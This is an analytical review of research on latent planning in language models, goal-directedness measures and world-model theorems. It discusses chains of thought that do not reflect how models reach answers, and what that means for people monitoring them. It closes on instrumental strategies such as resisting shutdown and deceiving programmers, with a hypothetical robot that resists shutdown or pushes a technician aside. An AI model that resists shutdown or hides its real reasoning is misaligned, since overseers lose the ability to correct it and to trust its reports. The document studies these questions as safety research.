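The second condition rules out cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and it might not write "Austin" later without that representation. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation doesn't affect its choice of "is".

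Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which needed "an". All five models wrote "a" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

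Working out the noun wasn't the smaller models' only difficulty. In a similar task, a model had to complete a sentence about some dogs, all but one of which had left. Some of the smaller models got the number right but the verb wrong, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active when it reached "is", and they activated other features that favour "an". To test whether such features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases that the models got right and multiplied them by five in cases that the models got wrong. Zeroing them made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor boosting had much effect when the right word was "a", probably because "a" is so common that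 a model can write it without looking ahead.

There are reasons to doubt two explanations that don't involve planning. The "accountant" features might favour "an" directly, because the two words often go together. When the researchers froze all the other features so that only this direct influence remained, the effect was much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is harder to believe for "is 1 dog", where the models also seemed to plan.

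A model can choose a word because of the word it is going to write next. This is planning over a very short distance, and models do it inconsistently. In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun that follows, and none of the Qwen-3 models got more than about 60 per cent of the "la" cases right. They had few planning features for these sentences, so changing those features had little effect.

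### A plan for a rhyme, or a memory of one

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it mostly seemed to improvise, writing much of the second line with little sign of planning. Towards the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active, and these made the model retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

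The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, given that these models often fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

To test for backward planning, they compared lines the model had written with and without this change. They deleted the last word of each line and had the model fill it in while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily at the end of those lines, but it didn't. They did find some signs of planning over a few words. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active just before the model wrote "in the night", but such features appeared in only a small minority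 of couplets.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. Using a simpler method, they averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference when the model reached the end of a new line. In one poem, a house of "reddish brick" had stood for years "enduring every trick", but after the change it had endured "sun and rain".

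To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the whole first line and the last word of the second, so that only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. Every model filled in a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, and most did about as well with lines written under steering. They also gave the models questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, steering from one noun to the other changed how often the model wrote "a" and "an".

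The two teams may disagree about couplets because they tested them differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word. The steering may have produced the rhyme regardless of the rest of the line, hiding a small difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues' test could instead mistake a shared topic for planning. First lines that end in "-ight" may often be about nights and lights, so the average of their activations could encode a topic as well as a sound. A second line about the moon makes "night" easy to guess, even if the model had not planned the ending when it wrote the line.

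The location of the supposed plan is also a problem. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of model. A model that has just read "brick" has information about how "brick" sounds, and changing that information may only alter its memory of the word it has to match. The same doubt applies to Pfeiffer and Foster's rats.

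In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked more closely at the line break in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme better from the activations at the line break than from those at later positions. They then replaced the line-break activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, this produced the other poem's rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. It almost never did in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although probes could predict the rhyme in those models too. Both still relied on the last word of the first line.

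The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and its margin of error runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast with the other models is large, and it shows why a successful probe isn't enough. Ma and Rui also found that five components of the Gemma model carry most of the information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. That information may only specify a rhyme with "light", though, and not the word "night". The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model has picked a particular word.

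### How far ahead?

A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, far more than the eight or so it takes to finish a couplet. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, examined the activations of two models as they wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that the researchers had trained on the tasks. From the activations at each token, the researchers tried to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

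In one of the tasks, Parity, the models had to work through a list in writing and say whether a certain digit appeared an even or an odd number of times. When Qwen3-32B had counted all but the last digit, the researchers' predictions of its answer were still at chance, with a probability of 0.51 for the correct one. After the last digit, that probability was 0.94. On common-sense questions, the researchers could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to answer immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a rough early sense of the answer to an easy problem but otherwise look only a short way ahead.

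Their results show that the models hadn't solved the problem before they wrote out the solution, but it is less clear that the models had no plan. A traveller can plan to check the departures board at the airport without knowing which gate it will show. Likewise, a model that starts counting digits may represent that counting will give the answer, though it can't yet represent the answer itself.

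Yan, Zhu and Sanborn suggest in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) that language models plan badly at first and improve as they write. On their account, a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its first plan relies too much on general expectations from training. As the model writes, more of the text is in its own style, and its plans become more stable.

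Researchers asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of random British adults 60 times in a row. They then used the activations at each point to predict the number the model would give about three guesses later. The predictions were much weaker at the start of the sequence than near the end, when they accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

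This may not be planning. The researchers had the models choose the most probable token every time, which can make a model fall into a repetitive pattern. Its later numbers would be as easy to predict as 0, 2, 4, 6. The evidence for false first steps is also mixed. In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and continued the list. When the true average was 10, the 8-billion-parameter model's first number averaged −1.9 after real samples and 9.4 after samples it had produced itself. When the true average was 30, its own samples made it less accurate. The other model showed no clear difference between the two kinds of samples for any average.

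These studies disagree partly because they count different things as planning:

| Study | What counts as planning | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes that word and earlier words that suit it | Planning for the next word or so in larger models, but little in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of a line or question changes both the ending and the words that lead to it | Some planning in all 23 models |
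| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations at one position redirects the rhyme | A rhyme in use at the line break in one model |
| Xu and colleagues | Activations predict the later course of the reasoning | Mostly short-range prediction |
| Yan and colleagues | Activations predict later outputs | Weak prediction at first, stronger later |

Only the first two definitions require the expected ending to affect what the model writes on the way there. This requirement is what matters for consequentialist cognition, because a model that chooses "an" in order to write "accountant" is choosing an action for what it leads to, whereas an ending can be predictable without any such choice.

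### A table of shallow circuits?

One sceptical view is that language models do so much without seeming to pursue goals relentlessly because they don't search for ways to reach outcomes at all. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A model has a fixed number of layers, so whatever it computes for one token has to be fairly shallow.
2. A large network can store an enormous number of shallow circuits, because they can overlap in the same neurons.
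3. Another shallow process picks out the circuits that suit the text so far, and their results combine into the next token.
4. A model can therefore be very capable without containing a general search for actions that lead to a goal.

The view fits how models often behave when they fail. They tend to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of the failure to work out a new one. Its proponents also point to a bottleneck between runs. If a model passes only a token from one run to the next, and the token carries about ten bits, then the next run receives no more information than a choice among 1,024 options would provide.

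Besides the token, each run can use the internal results of earlier runs through attention, and these contain far more than ten bits. This is how the "rabbit" features at the line break could influence "like" several words later without appearing in the text. The number of layers limits this, since each result can only feed into higher layers.

A model can also build a long chain of reasoning from many short steps if it writes them down, and the whole chain may work quite differently from the individual steps. A sceptic can compare the model to a line of identical people, each of whom hears everything said so far, thinks for a second and adds one word. They would find it hard to carry out a complicated search this way, though it would be easier if each person could also look at the others' notes, as attention allows.

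People have similar limits. They can keep only a few things in mind at once, and much of what they do quickly is recognising a situation and doing what usually works, as the fire officers did most of the time. We still say that people can plan, because they sometimes do more than this, as the officer who settled on the ladder belt did. People can probably keep more in mind while they think than a single token can carry, but this difference matters less because attention lets a model use what it computed at earlier tokens.

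Studies of models' internal workings support part of the sceptical view. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked like an entry in an addition table, matching a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The same table entry helped the model predict the year in a journal citation, which required adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

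Circuits can also feed into one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento. It also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step reasoning.

Planning circuits seem to be similarly specialised. Maar and colleagues found that the components that carry a rhyme forward in one Gemma model contribute little when it answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that are most common in training. They also suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. When a model learns from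 text it has written itself, as in some reinforcement learning, the wrong "a" stays in the text and the model has to continue from it.

The sceptical view is wrong if it treats "shallow" as the opposite of "planning". The circuit that links "accountant" to "an" is very shallow, but it represents a coming word and uses that representation to select the current one. It lacks generality. If planning requires a search through many possible actions, the circuit doesn't plan, but an officer who imagined only one option might not be planning either.

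*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. This claim is about when models succeed, not how they work inside. If it is right, how rare a task is, compared with how difficult it is, should matter more for models than for people, for example in a version of chess with slightly altered rules. The theory may explain why the Qwen-3 models have trouble with "el" and "la", since they are much better at English and Chinese than at Spanish. But a model that plans only in familiar kinds of text would still be planning in those texts.

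### When the reasoning has to be written down

The limit on layers suggests that some tasks are too long for latent planning. If each step depends on the one before, and there are more steps than fit into a model's layers, the model has to write something down or find a shortcut. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' results, in which models answering without a chain of thought did little better than chance on Parity and on a task called Cycle. In Cycle, the model sees a list of links that form either one loop or two, and has to say whether a path connects two points. The obvious method is to follow the links one at a time.

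Other questions need no written reasoning. Xu and colleagues built a system that checked the first five tokens of a chain of thought and skipped the rest if an answer already seemed clear. With Qwen3-32B, it skipped the reasoning on 16 per cent of the common-sense questions and 12 per cent of the general-knowledge questions, but never on Parity. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

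All the open models in these experiments are small compared with the leading models of 2026. If latent planning improves with size, as Hanna and Ameisen found, larger models probably do more planning without writing it down. They still have a fixed number of layers, so some version of Cycle should be too long for each of them to solve this way.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not describe how it reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its reply described the method people learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign of this method in the model's activity. They point out that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating explanations that people had written. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also gave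 plausible but wrong explanations.

That explanation came after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before it and could help produce it. But in 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer models trained to reason at length also don't always write down what influenced their answers.

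Maar and colleagues interpret these results as latent planning, in which the model settles on the suggested answer before it starts to write and the reasoning then leads up to that answer, as the line of verse led up to "rabbit". If they are right, a chain of thought can follow from a plan that it never mentions. But the suggestion stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it could sway each step of the reasoning even if the model had not settled on an answer in advance. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by hiding the suggestion from the model after the first few words of reasoning and checking whether the rest still led to the wrong answer.

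People who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought need the text to reflect what the system is doing. They can probably trust a chain of thought more if the model needed it to reach its answer. On Parity, the models could do little better than guess without a written count, and the answer appeared in their activations only when the count was complete, so they almost certainly relied at least partly on the count. When a model argues for an answer it could have given straight away, the argument may have had no effect on the answer.

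## Does planning-like behaviour prove that there is a planner inside?

If a language model can misdescribe its own reasoning, someone who can't examine its activations has to judge it by what it does. But a system might reach its goal from many starting points, and find another route when something blocks the first, without any internal forecast, even though it looks as though it plans.

### Acting as if

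On the behavioural view, it hardly matters whether there is a forecast. The economist Milton Friedman gave a well-known defence of this view in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). Suppose we predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the formulas for the best paths, measures the angles by eye and calculates almost instantly. Our predictions will be excellent, although nobody thinks he does this. We can rely on them because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow get much the same results. Friedman was defending economists who assume that firms maximise their returns, and he thought it didn't matter whether managers do the calculations.

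He also suggested that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. The billiard player may well predict where the ball will go, even if he uses no formulas, while a leaf predicts nothing. An "as if" explanation applies to both in the same way, which is fine if we only want to predict where the leaves will be.

In Dennett's version, the *intentional stance*, we predict what a thing will do from what it ought to believe and want, rather than from its physics or design. In "True Believers" (1981), he raised the objection to his own view that a lectern behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He answered that this description doesn't help us predict anything about the lectern that we couldn't predict already. The behavioural view therefore depends on how much a supposed goal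 adds to our predictions.

### A goal for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, showed how general the lectern problem is in "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" (2018). He was responding to the argument that a capable AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. Shah pointed out that we can describe *any* behaviour this way:

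1. Take any policy, which gives an action for every possible history of what has happened so far.
2. Define a utility function over complete histories. A history scores 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.
3. A system that follows the policy is certain to score 1, whatever the world does. If it ever acted differently, it would score 0.
4. The system therefore maximises expected utility.

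One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. It gets the maximum score from a utility function that rewards twitching at every moment. We can construct such a function for any policy, so knowing that a system maximises *some* utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do. It also doesn't help us determine whether the system forecasts, since a loose wire could be making the robot twitch.

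The construction doesn't refute the behavioural view, but it does mean that the view needs a stricter test than whether some goal fits.

### When a goal predicts better than a list

One test is whether naming a goal describes the behaviour more briefly than listing the actions. Suppose a rat makes ten left-or-right turns on its way to some pellets. Listing the turns takes 10 bits, one for each. Suppose that writing "it takes the shortest way to the pellets" takes 50 bits for someone who has a map of the maze. For one run, the list is shorter. But if the experimenter starts the rat from 20 different places, each ten turns away, the lists take 200 bits and the goal still takes 50, so the goal now looks like a real pattern in what the rat does. Shah's utility functions never pass this test, because writing one down requires writing down the whole policy.

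Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed a test along these lines in 2018. They used Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours simple utility functions, to estimate whether a system is an agent or just a device. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. For a single decision, the assumed pursuer of the goal chooses action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *d* in *s*). The number β measures how competently it pursues the goal. If β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. If there are *k* possible actions, the score is:

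G = the maximum over β of E[log P(d given s, β) − log(1/k)]

E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β predicts that rate. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident.

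This avoids Shah's problem only if the person measuring decides in advance what the goal can be about. If the goal can be about the mouse's own movements, every mouse that behaves consistently gets the maximum score, just like the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals about other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

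The score also drops when a goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, the researchers computed the best behaviour for reaching a target in a small grid, then enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for pursuing the target fell, because many aimless routes would also have ended there.

The result still depends on what someone chooses to measure. If the mouse is after water and nobody thinks to test for that, its score could be misleadingly low. The measure also covers only the situations the system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early choice that leads them to different parts of the world. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or internal states.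 That seems too pessimistic about the mouse, because anyone can check its score once they agree to test for cheese, but it is a fair warning about systems whose possible goals nobody can list.

Even a perfect measure of this kind couldn't detect a planner. A mouse gets the maximum score if its brain contains just two rules, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right". So does a mouse that imagines both journeys and compares them, because the formula uses only the mouse's behaviour.

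### A table with every answer in it

In 2019, the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, has an index page called *Agent-Structure Problem*. The page describes the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must also have the internal structure of an agent, which usually involves some kind of search. A natural first attempt at describing that structure includes a world model, a goal and a search, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist.

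A giant lookup table could behave as if it were planning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. A similar table could list a good move for every chess position. A machine that looked up each position and made the listed move could play brilliantly without predicting anything. It might not even have a tendency, like the early queen moves of Dennett's chess program, that would suggest how it works.

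Something had to fill in such a table, though, so it isn't a direct counterexample. Chess programmers worked backwards from finished games to build tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces. Copying out only the best move for each position would give a table that plays these endings perfectly and contains no forecasts, but the process that produced it would still have involved many forecasts. A short program that prints every possible table, good and bad, doesn't avoid the need for such a process, since someone would still have to find the good table and might need to plan to do so.

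These replies suggest the wider claim that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. This claim is much more plausible, but it implies only that there was a planner somewhere, which is of little use to someone who wants to know whether this machine is planning now.

The claim could also become true by definition. If we define "world model" and "search" so loosely that a *Sphex* wasp and its evolution together count as one planner, almost anything will count. The claim would be just as empty if we defined agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. To be informative, it needs a description of the behaviour that doesn't mention the architecture, and a description of the architecture that excludes at least the table.

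### Trying to turn the question into a theorem

John Wentworth took up the problem in 2022, emphasising systems that steer distant parts of the world. A solution would be a *selection theorem*, a proof that selecting systems for a certain kind of behaviour produces a certain kind of structure.

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sketches what a theorem might look like. A policy and an environment take turns. The environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes and sends another observation. The sketch then goes as follows:

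1. Run every policy in a large class in every environment in a varied class, for a certain time.
2. Score each policy on how well it did across all the environments.
3. Discard those that scored too low.
4. Discard those whose descriptions are too long.
5. Ask how agent-like the remaining policies must be.

Altair calls a policy agent-like if it has a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose the result it prefers. Altair hopes that as the trial gets longer, the required score higher and the length limit tighter, the policies that still qualify must come closer to this structure. The limit must still leave room for at least one real agent, because a very short program, such as one of ten lines, can't do much.

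Altair acknowledges that this isn't yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent-like structure or most of the other terms. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof. A whole group of policies, Altair accepts, might perform perfectly in the long run without any agent-like structure.

The fourth step is meant to exclude lookup tables. Suppose a policy receives a 0 or a 1 at each time step and must respond to the whole sequence so far. A table for 10 time steps needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and a table for 20 needs 2,097,150. A program that counts the 1s and responds to the total is the same length in both cases.

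*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes this precise. Someone could compress a table by giving short codes to its entries, with the shortest codes for the commonest ones. But a table that covers *n* tests has 2n entries, one input and one output for each test, and there is a limit to how short the codes can be. If an entry appears *m* times, its code needs about log₂(2n/m) bits. When all the entries are different, the whole table needs at least:

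2n × log₂(2n) bits

Suppose we know that the program inside a black box is 1,000 bits long. After the box has given 70 correct answers, a table of them would need at least 140 × log₂(140) = 998 bits, so the program could still contain one. After 71, the table would need at least 1,015 bits, so the program can't contain a table of all the answers the box has given.

It takes more tests when many inputs share an output. If 64 different inputs lead to only two outputs, equally often, the table needs 576 bits, compared with 896 if every output were different. This matters for policies because they often choose among a few actions in a very large number of situations.

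For a large neural network, the argument takes more tests than anyone could check by hand. A language model with 14 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 224 billion bits. Even if every input and output were different, it would take about 3.4 billion correct answers to show that the model hadn't stored them all. Showing that it can't have stored an answer to *every* possible question is much easier, because there are far more possible sentences than the model has room for.

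If we rule out a pure table, we still don't know what is there instead. A program could combine calculation and lookup, for example by taking the last digit of a number and looking up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. People who discussed the argument pointed out that most real programs are mixtures like this, and that the algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table.

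A short program can also solve an unlimited number of problems without planning. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, where a program can always find the exit by keeping to the left wall. Someone who watched it solve a thousand new mazes, and checked that it was too short to contain a thousand routes, would still be wrong to conclude that it planned any of them.

### What robust behaviour does prove

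Another way to exclude tables is to keep enlarging the world and add up a policy's chances of success over the growing set of starting points and goals. A finite table eventually fails to cover some cases, so it needs a default action for those. If the table solves 100 cases and its default action, such as always going left, solves none of the others, its total stays at 100 however large the world gets. A policy that solves half of all cases has a total of 500 in a world with 1,000 cases and 500,000 in a world with a million.

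In general, a table's total can't grow faster than that of its default action alone. So if a policy's total grows faster than that of every policy that always does the same thing, it isn't a table. This is a proof about structure from behaviour, as long as we make one assumption about how the policy works, which is that it runs on a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The argument then continues:

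1. Because the policy isn't a table with a default, there are at least two actions that it takes in response to infinitely many different inputs.
2. A machine with finitely many states can only deal with infinitely many inputs by returning to some of the same states.
3. The machine must therefore contain at least two distinct loops, one for each of those actions.

The proof is valid, and the loops show that the machine treats many inputs as alike, which a table doesn't do. But they are a very small part of what an agent would need. A thermostat also has two such loops, because it switches the heating on after infinitely many possible histories of temperature readings and off after infinitely many others.

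### The world model in a general agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result about world models in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can question it can work out from its choices alone how its world behaves.

They make the following assumptions about the world:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
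- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a series of steps, such as "get to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between series, as in the paper's example of a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest series. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

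Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and P̂ the estimate that we get from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues show that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.22 for goals of depth 11, within 0.07 for depth 101 and within 0.02 for depth 1,001. Long goals can compensate for poor performance, so even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may perform only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, gives an estimate within 0.07 at depth 1,001. The estimates are less informative about rare events, because an error of 0.02 is large for something that happens one time in a hundred.

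### Reading the model from the choices

The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and we don't know that figure. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step left first, then press the button ten times and have the door open *at most* k times.
- Step right first, then press the button ten times and have the door open *more than* k times.

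The first step has no effect on the door. It only shows which way the robot has chosen. We ask again for each value of k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An ideal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so we estimate that the door opens about 3 times in 10. A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating this for every action and state lets us reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the robot.

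Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that simpler bets work too. We can ask the robot to bet either that the door will open *r* times in a row or that it will stay shut *s* times in a row. The door opens once with probability 0.3 and stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.34, so an ideal robot bets that it will stay shut. The probability that it stays shut four times in a row is only 0.24, so the robot then bets on one opening. From these two answers alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

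Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the world's probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.17 with the least experience and the shortest goals to 0.03 with the most experience and the longest goals. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

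But these model-based agents each learned an explicit model of the world and planned with it, so the experiment recovered a model already known to be there. It shows that the method works on imperfect agents, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, and for that case we have only the proof.

The theorem differs from two older results that people sometimes cite for the same purpose. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences meet certain standards of rationality acts as if they had beliefs and a utility function. But as Richens and colleagues point out, we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random, and these beliefs needn't match the real world. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* (1970) shows, under strong assumptions, that a good controller always responds to the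 same state in the same way. It is sometimes taken to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but a controller that does the same thing in every state would also meet the theorem's condition. The newer theorem is much more informative because it lets us recover the real probabilities.

### From a model to a search

Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy encodes a world model. They don't prove that the agent uses this model for planning or anything else, and they explicitly don't claim that a general agent must plan.

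"Contains" here means only that we can work out the information from the agent's answers. For each probability, the proof needs only about as many bets as the agent has attempts at the action, which is ten for the door. Someone could write the ten right answers on a card, and a robot that read its first step from the card would pass. We could recover the figure of 0.3 from the card as easily as from a robot that had studied the door for years. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous and that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one. In this loose sense, an agent can have a world model without having anything that predicts.

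Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully see, and his proof makes the gap especially clear. To do as well as possible on the bets, an agent needs to choose only its first step well. After that it can wander at random, because it will eventually reach the button and the goals set no time limit. It only has to understand which of two events is more likely. The proof works even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

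There is also an exception for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is ideal only for goals about the next state, its choices put no limits on any single probability. Suppose a robot wants a lamp to come on now and pulls the left of two levers. That choice is consistent with the left lever working 60 per cent of the time and the right one 50, with the left working 90 per cent and the right 10, or with both hardly ever working.

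This exception is narrower than it sounds. We can still infer from the robot's choice that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right one, so the robot isn't ignorant of its world. More importantly, it might forecast what each lever will do, compare the forecasts and pull the better one, which would fully meet the internal requirement. We just couldn't reconstruct the numbers it used from its behaviour. So an agent can have a recoverable world model without forecasting, like the robot with the card, or forecast without having a recoverable one.

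The case for a planner gets stronger if we combine the theorem with the argument about size. A card can hold ten answers, but the number of possible goals increases doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no machine of reasonable size could store an answer to each. An agent that could pursue all of them would have to work out most of its answers from information that many goals share. For the bets about the door, the natural way to do that is to estimate how likely each option is to succeed and pick the better one, which means using a forecast to guide a choice. Nobody has proved that this is the only compact method, though, and the program that follows the left wall shows that a compact solution can be one we weren't looking for.

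The theorem also hardly applies to the systems for which there is good evidence of planning. The Sokoban networks pursue a single goal, so they are far less general than the theorem assumes. Researchers found the networks' plans by examining and changing the numbers inside them. A theorem about behaviour would have given no reason to expect those plans or to rule them out.

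## Does the difference change what a system will do?

A program that keeps to the left wall and a program that plans its route from a map will both get out of any maze without loops. If someone builds a free-standing block of walls in the middle of the maze and starts both programs beside it, they will behave differently. The wall-following program will circle the block forever, while the planning program will leave because it can work out that circling never reaches the exit.

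A system that forecasts can use a method it has never been rewarded for, as long as it can predict that the method will work. A system whose behaviour comes from past outcomes applies what worked before to similar situations. This often goes well and can even look inventive. A dog that has learned to open the kitchen door by pressing the handle may press the next handle it sees and get into the larder, without having predicted that there would be food inside. But we have no reason to expect the dog to fetch a stool to reach a handle that is too high.

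The difference matters most to people who worry that an AI system will do something harmful that nobody trained it to do.

### Steps that help with almost any goal

Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election will both do better with money, information and good health. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental strategies* for steps such as acquiring these things, and call them "convergent" because agents with very different goals would arrive at them. Arbital lists some that would be worrying in an AI, including resisting shutdown, building further agents and deceiving its programmers.

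The usual example is an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. People expect it to make itself more intelligent if it can. Arbital points out that this assumes the AI is a consequentialist. If it couldn't foresee how greater intelligence would affect the number of paperclips, its preference for paperclips would give it no reason to improve itself.

Yudkowsky says that reasoning about instrumental strategies generally relies on at least pseudoconsequentialism, which means acting as if to bring about future outcomes without forecasting them. This minimum is reasonable because squirrels that store food and hedgehogs that roll into a ball can follow an instrumental strategy without knowing what it is for.

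Whether the lower bar is enough depends on how new the strategy is. Imagine a warehouse robot that has learned by reinforcement to deliver parcels:

- If technicians often switched it off during training, it delivered less in those runs, so training strengthened whatever made the switch harder to reach. The robot may now resist shutdown without any forecast.
- If nobody ever switched it off, but training rewarded it for pushing obstacles aside, it may push a technician away because he is standing where boxes usually stand.
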